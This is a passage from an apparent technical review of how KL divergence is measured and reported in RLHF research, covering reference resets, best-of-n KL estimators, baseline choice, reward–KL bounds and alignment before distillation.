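None of this evidence shows that KL from the latest reference is a fair measure to publish. Resetting the reference is a training choice, which researchers can judge by the final model's reward or accuracy. A published KL should instead let readers compare how far different methods moved their models.

In a run with several hard resets, the logged KL has a saw-tooth shape. It climbs between resets and drops to zero at each one, although the policy itself has not changed. The two-answer example shows one such drop:

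| Point in training | Probability of A | KL from latest reference | KL from first reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Just before the reset | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Just after the reset | 0.9 | 0 | 0.368 |
| End of the second round | 0.988 | 0.066 | 0.627 |

The final policy is almost ten times as far from the first reference as from the latest one. A researcher who reported only the KL from the latest reference could make it as small as they liked by resetting the reference just before training ends. If the reference is updated whenever the KL reaches a threshold, that threshold largely determines how high the reported KL can go.

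The Qwen experiments show the same problem. Zhang and Zhang recorded the average log-ratio between the policy and its current reference on training responses, which is close to a KL estimate. For GGPO, it was 6.0 nats with a fixed reference and 0.6 with resets every 160 updates. For AGRO, it was 19.2 and 3.8. The fixed-reference figures reflect up to 8,000 updates of change, while the figures with resets reflect at most 160, so comparing them cannot establish whether resets kept the final model closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Changing the reset schedule can also change the figure. AGRO's rose to 6.6 nats when resets came every 320 updates.

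On a reward–KL plot, GGPO with resets would appear to gain 13.6 points of accuracy with a tenth of the KL. A fair comparison would measure the KL of both versions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model they started from.

Gorbatovski and colleagues updated the reference during training in their method, TR-DPO, but measured KL from the original SFT model when they compared it with DPO. GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. At low KL, the two methods scored about the same. At higher KL, DPO's scores began to fall, while TR-DPO's continued to improve and reached a higher peak. TR-DPO's best policies were therefore further from the SFT model than DPO's. Readers could not have seen this if the paper had measured KL from the moving reference.

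### Verma's warning, and what the log is still good for

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a failure called reference drift, based on experience with small-scale training. Task reward and KL from the reference rise steadily while scores on a separate test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. The policy is exploiting the reward function instead of getting better at the task.

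Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001, ten times the value in ProRL, and considers resets about every 100 steps safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. Verma also warns that refreshing the reference "changes what KL means". If the reference is meant to preserve the pretrained model's abilities, replacing it weakens that protection. In that case, Verma prefers to keep the original reference and either raise β or stop earlier. The chapter's closing summary recommends regular resets but omits this exception.

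Resetting the reference during this kind of failure would also hide one of its symptoms, because the logged KL would return to zero while the model remained just as damaged. The risk is greater with a learned reward model, since a new reference does not make the reward model more accurate on the policy's new responses. Ackermann and colleagues studied this inaccuracy. Automatic checks reduce the risk, but a policy can still lose abilities that the checks do not cover.

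Supporters of a moving reference can reply that KL from the latest copy is still the right measure for diagnosing stability. If each interval between resets counts as a stage, the KL just before a reset is the stage KL. Liu, Diao and colleagues watched for sudden jumps in KL from the current reference and falling validation scores when deciding whether to intervene. This use also has theoretical support, because staying close to the latest reference limits how much a policy's probabilities can differ from those of the model that generated the training batch. Huang and colleagues show that large differences make gradient estimates noisier and convergence slower.

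KL from the SFT model is less useful than KL from the latest reference for noticing sudden changes during training. A jump of 2 nats is obvious when the policy was 1 nat from its latest reference, but it can look like ordinary variation when the policy is already 60 nats from the SFT model. An engineer deciding whether to stop a run therefore needs KL from the latest reference, even if the published comparison uses KL from the SFT model.

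## The view that KL cannot compare methods from any baseline

The arguments for each baseline so far depend on the assumption that methods can be compared fairly at equal KL if KL is measured from the same model. Gao and colleagues measured PPO and best-of-n from the same SFT model and still concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimised a policy. If they are right, choosing a better baseline cannot make the comparison fair.

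### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

In these experiments, a large gold reward model replaced human judges. The response it scored higher was always labelled as better, so the proxies' training labels had none of the inconsistency of human judgements. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. PPO trained the policy against a proxy, while best-of-n used a proxy to choose among the unchanged SFT model's responses.

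With d = √KL, the gold reward gained over the SFT model followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for the two methods. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Overoptimisation is the loss of gold reward from pushing the proxy too far. They chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails near zero KL, where its slope is infinite.

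Gold reward rises and then falls with KL for both methods, but reinforcement learning used far more KL in both phases. The curves also differ in shape, since best-of-n would lose its whole gain at 4 times the KL of its peak and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times, if the fits hold that far. Best-of-n picks from responses the SFT model gives, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the last, and PPO's KL grows much faster.

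Later papers found similar differences. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) used response length as the reward, so the proxy and gold rewards were the same, and best-of-n gave longer responses than PPO at the same KL. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that serve several objectives at once. On one dataset, a version of GRPO had about 40 times the KL from the reference policy of a model distilled from the paper's own decoding method (336 nats against 8.5), but a lower worst-case reward (0.78 against 1.00). A version of DPO had a KL of 0.58 nats and a worst-case reward of 0.39.

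### Why KL and reward come apart

Gao and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. Suppose the SFT model in the two-answer example opens each answer with "Sure" half the time and "Certainly" the other half, and training happens to make the policy always choose "Sure". This adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to the policy's KL of 0.368 nats and leaves its reward unchanged.

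The second problem is that a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. If, on 1% of prompts, a policy goes from giving answer A half the time to always giving it, and it doesn't change on the rest, its average KL is 0.007 nats. That 1% could be the prompts that matter most. Neither problem depends on which checkpoint the researcher measures from.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related limit on KL as a safeguard. If errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are not especially rare, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base model, even with a KL penalty. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so the result is mainly a warning about future sources of reward.

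How much this damages a reward–KL plot depends on what KL is supposed to represent. Gao and colleagues object to using it to measure how much optimisation has taken place. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a measure of what a policy may lose by moving away from the reference, because a policy close to the reference should keep most of its abilities. On that view, a method that increases KL through irrelevant changes deserves its worse position on the plot. Tang and colleagues similarly used KL as a budget when they compared online with offline training. But the studies of forgetting found only an uneven link between KL and lost abilities, so a reader can't assume that 10 nats means the same loss under two different methods.

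### Proxy reward as the horizontal axis

Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another measure of optimisation, since PPO and best-of-n both optimise it directly. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. PPO at first needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaks higher. This measure needs an earlier model only to set the zero point.

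The change of axis can reverse a conclusion, however. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the SFT model. The penalty acted like early stopping: it made the gold reward level off sooner but gave no more of it at any given KL. It did raise the proxy reward at each KL. A penalised run therefore reaches a given proxy reward at a lower KL, where it has less gold reward if the gold curve is still rising. The penalty looks neutral on the KL axis and harmful on the proxy axis. (The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.)

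Proxy reward is also a poor guide when methods use different proxies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example in which the base policy has a true reward of 0.31. The paper optimises a restricted family of policies against two faulty proxies. With the first, the policy reaches a proxy reward of 0.79 and a true reward of 0.60. With the second, the proxy reward rises to 0.87 but the true reward is 0.04, because that proxy's largest error is on a response the base policy already gives often. Proxy reward is also hard to use for DPO, which trains without a separate reward model. Researchers can score its responses with one afterwards, but DPO did not optimise that score.

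*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that average rewards also miss disagreements between proxy and gold rewards on the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. It therefore compares the whole distributions of the two rewards, using maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic measures how badly a proxy fails, not how far a policy has moved, so it would supplement a KL axis without replacing it.

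### The best-of-n formula

Gao and colleagues did not estimate the KL of best-of-n from samples. Like many other researchers, they used a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. To derive the formula, we can define u as the share of the SFT model's responses that have a lower reward than a given response. For a single response sampled from the SFT model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the probability density at u is n · uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 responses must all rank lower. The log-ratio of the two densities is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. Among selected responses, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

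The derivation assumes that every response is so rare that the n draws never repeat one. Real models do repeat responses, and each repeat increases n without adding a new candidate. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. In their simplest example, two answers are equally likely and one is better. Best-of-n gives the worse answer only when all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

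| n | Formula | Estimator of Beirami and colleagues | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and a δ of one in a million, that is 0.02 nats, so the formula works well for long, varied responses and moderate n. It works badly for short answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at n = 20. The formula has the same problem on tasks with automatic checks. If a quarter of a model's answers pass the check and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass, the KL of best-of-n cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

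The error puts best-of-n too far to the right on a reward–KL plot, so published curves based on the formula understate how well the method performs. Correcting them would strengthen the finding that best-of-n uses less KL than reinforcement learning.

The estimator in the table needs only one extra number, the probability ε that the sampled model gives to the selected response. Writing q for (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that n draws would all miss that response, the estimate is

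q · (log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/ε).

When the response is very rare, q is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the old formula. When n is large enough that the response is almost certain to appear, the estimate levels off near −log ε. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that its average is always at least the true KL, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. Individual estimates can vary widely when the result depends on whether one rare, high-reward response appears.

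### Softened best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a version of best-of-n that draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives the original model. As n grows, the resulting policy approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In an example with three possible responses, ordinary best-of-n stayed clearly below the best achievable reward–KL curve until n reached about 50, while the soft version could stay close to it. So some of the performance attributed to best-of-n in a reward–KL plot depends on how strongly it favours the highest-reward response.

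Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give an upper bound on the soft version's KL for rewards between 0 and a maximum M:

KL ≤ log(n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−M/λ))).

As λ approaches zero, the bound becomes log n, which is almost 1 nat looser than the usual formula when n is large. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the damage.

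The bound does not account for how likely the original model is to give high-reward responses. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) avoids this by estimating KL from the selection probabilities. The estimate is log n minus the entropy of those probabilities, averaged over many batches of n responses. It is zero when every response in a batch is equally likely to be selected and log n when one response is certain to be selected. On average, it is at least the true KL, at most the bound from Aminian and colleagues, and less than ln 2 above the KL that the method approaches as n grows. For ordinary best-of-n without ties it equals log n, so the estimator of Beirami and colleagues is the better choice there.

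### Best-of-n on a tuned policy

The formula's baseline is whichever model produced the n responses. Gao and colleagues sampled from the SFT model, which was also their baseline for PPO. If a researcher applies best-of-n to a policy already tuned with PPO or DPO, the formula gives an upper bound on KL from the tuned policy, not from the SFT model.

In the two-answer example, the tuned policy gives A a probability of 0.9, and best-of-4 raises this to 0.9999. The formula gives 0.64 nats for any model at n = 4, but the true KL here is 0.105 nats from the tuned policy and 0.692 nats from the SFT model. The tuned policy is itself 0.368 nats from the SFT model. Adding that to the formula's 0.64 gives 1.00, which overestimates the total KL from the SFT model, while adding it to the exact 0.105 gives 0.47, an underestimate.

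*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* applies blockwise selection to a DPO model. The method draws K continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats this until the response is complete. With K = 8, the paper reports a "total" KL of about 5 nats. Half of this is the DPO model's KL from the base model, and the other half comes from a blockwise version of the formula, which bounds KL from the DPO model. The combined method narrowly beats blockwise selection from the base model at larger KLs, but a narrow win is not good evidence that it is better when KL is calculated this way.

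An exact calculation is available:

KL(best-of-n‖SFT) = KL(best-of-n‖tuned) + the average of log(tuned(y|x)/SFT(y|x)) over selected responses.

The second term differs from the tuned policy's KL from the SFT model because it averages over the responses that best-of-n selects, not over everything the tuned policy produces. In the example, the second term is 0.588 nats and the tuned policy's KL is 0.368 nats. Researchers can compute the second term from the selected responses and use the estimator of Beirami and colleagues for the first.

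### Where KL still ranks runs

Gao and colleagues accept that KL works well within a single method. Their fitted curves changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policy sizes. These regularities are enough for an engineer to decide when to stop a PPO run.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) supports using KL to compare closely matched runs. Its runs branched from one checkpoint and differed in how the researchers had edited the reward model. Late in training, runs with a higher KL from the branch point than a placebo run tended to do worse on gold reward, with a rank correlation of −0.89 in the first batch and −0.77 in a replication. Response length did not explain the pattern, because its correlation with the extra KL fell from 0.83 in the first batch to 0.26 in the replication.

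The analysis was exploratory, and a model that predicted the proxy's failures from KL and features of the edits did not carry over from one batch to the other. KL could therefore rank the runs within a batch but not predict the size of the effect in a new one. The direction of the ranking also depends on timing, because runs with more KL tend to be better before the gold reward peaks.

Comparisons between PPO and a close relative such as KLQ fall between these cases and the contrast with best-of-n. Both algorithms update the same SFT model on its own responses using the same reward, so they have fewer reasons to use KL differently, but they still could. The square-root bound that Aouad and colleagues proved doesn't rule this out, because it limits every method's gain without implying that all methods come equally close to the limit.

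### Other measures of distance

Several researchers have proposed replacing KL with another distance, but most have tested their proposals as training penalties, not as the horizontal axis of a published comparison. A paper that adopted one of these distances would still need to name a baseline, because each distance measures change from a reference policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for chi-squared divergence instead of KL. Chi-squared averages the ratio π(y|x)/ref(y|x) over the policy's responses and subtracts 1, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. The paper applies chi-squared to occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. This matters when small changes in an agent's actions lead it to new situations. If each response to a prompt counts as a single action, the occupancy measure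 is just the distribution of prompts and responses, so the only remaining change is from KL to chi-squared.

They prove that proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward if the two rewards are correlated under the base policy. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and RLHF, results usually depended less on the strength of the penalty with chi-squared than with KL, and true reward was often higher.

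Chi-squared limits increases in rare responses much more tightly than KL does, which addresses the second of Gao and colleagues' reasons. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) calculates how far a policy can raise the probability of one rare action within a fixed budget. With a KL budget of 0.5 nats, a one-in-a-million response can rise to about 5%. With a chi-squared budget of 0.5, it can rise to only about 0.07%. The two budgets are in different units, but the ratio between the limits grows as the response gets rarer. For a one-in-a-hundred-million response, the limits are 3.5% and 0.007%.

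The same strictness makes chi-squared hard to report. It is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so a policy 10 nats from its reference has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. A few extreme responses can also dominate any estimate from samples. Chi-squared still counts irrelevant changes, and in the two-answer example, always opening with "Sure" would raise it from 0.64 to 2.28.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses KL's sensitivity to irrelevant changes. KL treats a switch between two synonyms like a switch between two unrelated words. Wasserstein distance measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one token distribution into the other, and shifts between tokens close in meaning count for less. The paper uses an approximation called the Sinkhorn distance, which beat penalties based on KL and related divergences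 on dialogue with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. But the user chooses how much each shift counts, so two papers could report different distances for the same pair of models unless they agreed on this weighting as well as a baseline.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, see "no universal reason" to use KL and propose a distance that depends on the reward model. They trained ten reward models in the same way and found that their scores varied much more for some responses than for others. Their distance heavily penalises changes to the probability of responses whose reward is uncertain. They prove that, for small updates and normally distributed reward errors, using this distance minimises the risk that the resulting policy is worse than the reference.

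The exact version is impractical for whole responses from a language model, so the proposed algorithm keeps the usual KL limit, centres each reward and divides it by its estimated variance. On Qwen2.5-7B, with the widest limit tested, this algorithm had a 5% probability of doing worse than the reference, compared with 64% for ordinary PPO. This is good evidence for adjusting the reward but weaker evidence for the proposed distance. The proof also stops applying once updates are large enough to push some probabilities to zero. In simulations far beyond that point, the proposed distance was riskier than a plain Euclidean one in one case out of twenty.

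## How changing the baseline changes the result

Changing the baseline usually changes each method's KL by a different amount, so it can reverse how the methods rank. The baseline also affects how much reward a policy can gain at a given KL.

### The change-of-baseline identity

Let b be the pretrained model and s the SFT model. For any response y to a prompt x, the log-ratio between a policy π and the pretrained model splits into two parts:

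log(π(y|x)/b(y|x)) = log(π(y|x)/s(y|x)) + log(s(y|x)/b(y|x)).

Averaging both sides over responses drawn from π gives

KL(π‖b) = KL(π‖s) + E_π[log(s/b)],

where E_π means the average over π's responses. The identity is exact as long as both b and s give some probability to every response that π can produce. The exact KL of best-of-n on a tuned policy came from the same step.

The last term is the correction for changing the baseline. It is high when the policy mostly gives responses that SFT made more likely, for which log(s/b) is positive, and negative when the policy mostly gives responses that SFT made less likely. In DPO's terms, log(s/b) is the reward that SFT implicitly optimised, and the correction is the policy's average reward. The correction depends on π, so it can differ between two methods that start from the same SFT model.

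A negative correction can make KL from the pretrained model fall during training. Suppose that, in the two-answer example, the pretrained model gave A a probability of 0.9, SFT lowered it to 0.5, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 0.9. During reinforcement learning, KL from the SFT model rises from 0 to 0.368 nats, while KL from the pretrained model falls from 0.511 nats to 0. The fine-tuning results of Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen in real models.

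### Two policies that swap places

Three possible answers are enough for a change of baseline to reverse the ranking of two policies by KL divergence. In the table below, answer 3 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. SFT swapped the probabilities of answers 1 and 2 and left the probability of answer 3 unchanged. P and Q are trained policies, each with an average reward of 0.40.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
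|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model b | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SFT model s | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Policy P | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Policy Q | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| log(s/b) | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

P's KL from the SFT model is

0.15 × ln(0.15/0.20) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.70) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.10) = −0.04 − 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats.

The same sum for Q gives 0.69 nats. P's correction is 0.15 × (−1.25) + 0.45 × 1.25 = 0.38, and Q's is −0.38 because its first two probabilities are swapped.

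| | KL from s | Correction | KL from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Policy Q | 0.69 | −0.38 | 0.31 |

P and Q get the same reward, but P has less than half the KL of Q when KL is measured from the SFT model, and more than twice the KL of Q when it is measured from the pretrained model. A researcher with a KL limit of 0.5 nats would accept only P if the baseline were the SFT model, and only Q if it were the pretrained model.

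Both results are correct. Any policy that gives answer 3 with probability 0.40 has a KL of at least 0.311 nats from b, and the minimum from s is the same. P is almost exactly at this minimum when the baseline is s, and Q is when the baseline is b. Most of P's extra probability for answer 3 came from answer 2, the SFT model's most likely answer. P kept the preference between answers 1 and 2 that the model learned in SFT, while Q has the pretrained model's preference. Reinforcement learning would tend to produce something like P if it started from the SFT model, and something like Q if it started from the pretrained model.

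Which comparison is more useful depends on why SFT favoured answer 2. If answer 2 is a polite refusal and answer 1 a rude one, Q has lost a preference its developers wanted, and KL from the SFT model reflects that. If the two answers differ only in wording, the preference between them has no value, and a lower KL doesn't make either policy better.

### When a ranking cannot reverse

Subtracting the identity for Q from the identity for P gives

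KL(P‖b) − KL(Q‖b) = [KL(P‖s) − KL(Q‖s)] + [E_P[log(s/b)] − E_Q[log(s/b)]].

If the two corrections are equal, the new baseline changes both policies' KL by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. This happens when the methods differ only in ways that SFT did not affect, for example when both policies keep the answer format that SFT taught. The ranking also stays the same if the policy closer to s has the smaller correction.

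In other cases, the order depends on the sizes of the two differences. The corrections can differ by at most R × D, where R is the highest value of log(s/b) minus the lowest, and D is the total variation distance between the two policies (the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other). In the three-answer example, R is 2.51 and D is 0.30, so the limit is 0.75 nats, and the corrections do differ by that much. The gap between P and Q measured from s is 0.38 nats, which is small enough for the order to reverse. If the gap had been more than 0.75 nats, with the same R and D, P would have ranked ahead of Q from both baselines.

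R is usually too large in a language model for this guarantee to be of much use, because log(s/b) adds up over all the tokens in a response. Researchers who have the checkpoints, unlike readers who have only the published KLs, do not need the guarantee because they can average log(s/b) directly. They can reuse the responses they sampled to estimate KL from s, and only need to compute the probability of each response under b as well.

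### How much reward a baseline allows

In the three-answer example, the minimum KL needed for a reward of 0.40 is the same from both baselines only because both give answer 3 a probability of 0.10. If SFT had raised that probability to 0.20, a policy could have reached the same reward at a KL of 0.105 nats from the SFT model, about a third of the original minimum. The reward–KL frontier therefore depends on the rewards the baseline's responses receive.

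Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a general limit on the gain in average reward over the baseline:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · KL(π‖baseline)).

The parameter σ describes the spread of reward among the baseline's responses. The bound requires this reward to be sub-Gaussian, which means that, for every number t,

log of the average of exp(t · (r − mean reward)) ≤ t²σ²/2.

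In words, extreme rewards are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For normally distributed rewards, σ is the standard deviation, and for rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most 0.5. Aouad and colleagues later proved a bound of the same form, but the inequality is older than both papers. Mroueh takes it from a 2013 textbook on concentration inequalities by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart.

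The proof is short. A standard property of KL, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, implies that for any positive t,

t · gain ≤ KL + log of the average of exp(t · (r − mean reward)),

where the average is over the baseline's responses. The sub-Gaussian condition limits the last term to t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2. This expression is smallest when t = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 · KL).

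At a KL of 2 nats, the gain is at most 2 if the baseline has σ = 1 and at most 1 if it has σ = 0.5. This limit applies to every policy at that KL, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. The limit can be higher if the baseline's rewards have heavier tails. Under the looser sub-gamma condition, which adds a parameter c, the limit is σ√(2 · KL) + c · KL.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound with an exact value. For the best policy π\* under a KL penalty with coefficient β, they prove that

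gain = β · (KL(π\*‖base) + KL(base‖π\*)).

In the original two-answer example, the coefficient was 0.455 and the two KLs were 0.368 and 0.511 nats. This gives a gain of 0.455 × (0.368 + 0.511) = 0.40, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 during training. When rewards are normally distributed, the two KLs are equal and the best policy reaches the σ√(2 · KL) limit exactly.

The gain also equals a covariance over the base model's responses, so researchers can estimate the whole frontier from the base model's samples and their rewards, before any training. The experiments covered summarisation with Pythia-1B and safety with Zephyr-7B, using 10,000 responses per prompt, though about 1,000 were usually enough. Best-of-n came close to the frontier at every KL, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. The frontier depends on the base model but not on the algorithm, and the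 base model in this paper had already been through SFT.

### A better start with less room to improve

SFT can raise a model's average reward and narrow its spread at the same time. Suppose two SFT models have normally distributed rewards. The first has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.8 and a σ of 0.5. If each policy may move 0.5 nats from its own SFT model, the best attainable average rewards are 1.0 and 1.3. At 2 nats, they are 2.0 and 1.8. The second model is the better baseline only if training moves the policy less than 1.28 nats.

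*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a real pair of this kind. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on the same data once with the usual SFT loss and once with GEM, a method designed to keep the model's outputs varied. The two models scored about the same on chat questions when they gave a single response (24.5 for SFT and 24.9 for GEM), but the GEM model's outputs had much higher entropy, a measure of variety (0.76 against 0.42). When a reward model chose the best of 32 responses, the GEM model's win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher than the SFT model's.

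The usual formula puts best-of-32 at 2.5 nats from whichever model supplied the responses, so a plot based on it would show both models at the same KL but with different rewards. The true KLs may differ slightly, because the formula is only an upper bound. Greater variety also seems to help later training. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) used another SFT method that encourages diversity. It improved results after reinforcement learning by an average of 2.06 points on one model and 1.20 on another, across eight maths benchmarks.

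Entropy is only an indirect sign of σ, since a model can vary its wording without varying its reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the variance of the reward directly in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They note that it depends on both the reward model and the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's. They prove that low variance under the starting policy makes policy-gradient training slow. The minimum time needed to raise reward by a fixed amount grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles that minimum.

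In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, reward variance under the starting policy correlated at 0.98 with the increase in training reward after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the increase in ground-truth reward. The researchers had put all the reward models on a common scale, since doubling every reward would quadruple the variance. They then paired several starting policies with four public reward models, and the reward model that led to the highest ground-truth reward was not the same for every policy. These results concern the speed of training, while σ limits what any amount of training can achieve at a given KL. Both depend on how widely rewards vary among the baseline's own responses.

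### When reward is also measured from the start

Many papers plot the gain over the starting policy instead of the reward itself, as Gao and colleagues did by setting the initial policy's average reward to zero. If every method has the same starting policy, this shifts all the points up or down by the same amount. If the starting policies differ, each method's gain is measured from its own starting reward, and its KL divergence from its own starting policy.

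The same final policy can then appear at two different points. In the two-answer example, two runs can both end at a policy that gives A a probability of 0.9. The run that starts from the 50/50 SFT model gains 0.4 in reward at a KL of 0.368 nats. The run that starts from an SFT model that gives A a probability of 0.7 gains 0.2 at 0.116 nats. The first run looks better by total gain, but the second looks better by gain per nat (1.7, against 1.1 for the first). By gain per unit of √KL, the first looks better again (0.66, against 0.59 for the second). These differences come from the starting models, because both runs end at the same policy.

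Figures in *PriFT* (2026) show how far this can distort a ranking. The paper introduces two SFT methods that use the original model's probabilities. PriFT-prob weights each training token by its probability, and PriFT-mass drops tokens that rank too low. The paper compares them with ordinary SFT and with DFT, which weights tokens by the probabilities of the model as it trains. It then applies reinforcement learning to all four versions of Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives average accuracy on maths problems, in percent. The pretrained model scored 29.87.

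| SFT method | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain over own start | Gain over pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.22 | 42.67 | 19.45 | 12.80 |
| DFT | 36.36 | 39.63 | 3.27 | 9.76 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.65 | 46.23 | 9.58 | 16.36 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.21 | 47.65 | 8.44 | 17.78 |

Ordinary SFT has by far the largest gain over its starting score but only the third-best final score. It had lowered the pretrained model's accuracy by 6.65 points, so about a third of the later gain only made up for that loss. PriFT-mass has the best final score but the third-largest gain over its starting score. The last column subtracts the pretrained model's score from every result, which keeps the methods in the order of their final scores.

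Measuring each method from its own starting model can also exaggerate a real advantage. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) tested two alternative SFT losses on Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Both produced weaker SFT models than the usual loss but better models after DPO. A plot of gains would count both the lower starting score and the higher final score in the alternatives' favor, overstating their advantage in final score.

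### Aligning before distillation

The choice of starting model also matters when developers want a small final model. They often distil a large model first, by training a small one to imitate its outputs, and then align the small model. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that alignment should come first. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviours, and if a behaviour the developers want is among them, the distilled model is a poor starting point and reference for alignment training.

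Cha and Cho call a model's coverage its recall, which is the average log-probability the model assigns to samples from a ground-truth distribution. If one model's recall is 1 nat higher than another's, its KL(truth‖model) is 1 nat lower. They argue that low recall hinders alignment because the policy seldom produces the wanted behaviour, so training has few chances to reward it, and because the KL penalty discourages updates that would make it common.

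The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how the second effect works. If the wanted response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, training multiplies the odds of the wanted response by exp(1/β), whatever the reference model is. If distillation has cut those odds to a tenth, the odds after alignment are also a tenth of what they would have been. How much this matters depends on β, because the multiplier is 4.2 when β is 0.7 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

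Cha and Cho argue that DPO's gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response a very low probability. This cannot be true at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical and the DPO margin is zero, but the problem does arise later. For example, the reference might give the preferred response a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.5. With a β of 0.7, the gradient has fallen to about 6% of its initial strength by the time the log ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has risen by 5 nats. The preferred response is then still less than a third as likely as the rejected one.

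The first experiment used points on a plane instead of text. The ground truth was eight equal clusters, and alignment had to steer the model towards one of them. The broad model could represent six clusters, and the distilled model only three or four. The experiment used PPO, GRPO and DPO, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Aligning before distilling gave higher reward and more accurate targeting in nearly all settings, usually with less variation between seeds. With a strong KL penalty, distilling first sometimes gave higher overall recall, but only because the model spread its probability widely and missed the target.

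The second experiment used SmolLM2 language models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was the ground truth, and a 360-million-parameter model trained on its outputs was the broad reference. The narrow reference was a 135-million-parameter model distilled from the broad reference. Another small model supplied the reward by scoring the likelihood of each text. Both pipelines ended with a 135-million-parameter model, and β was 0.7.

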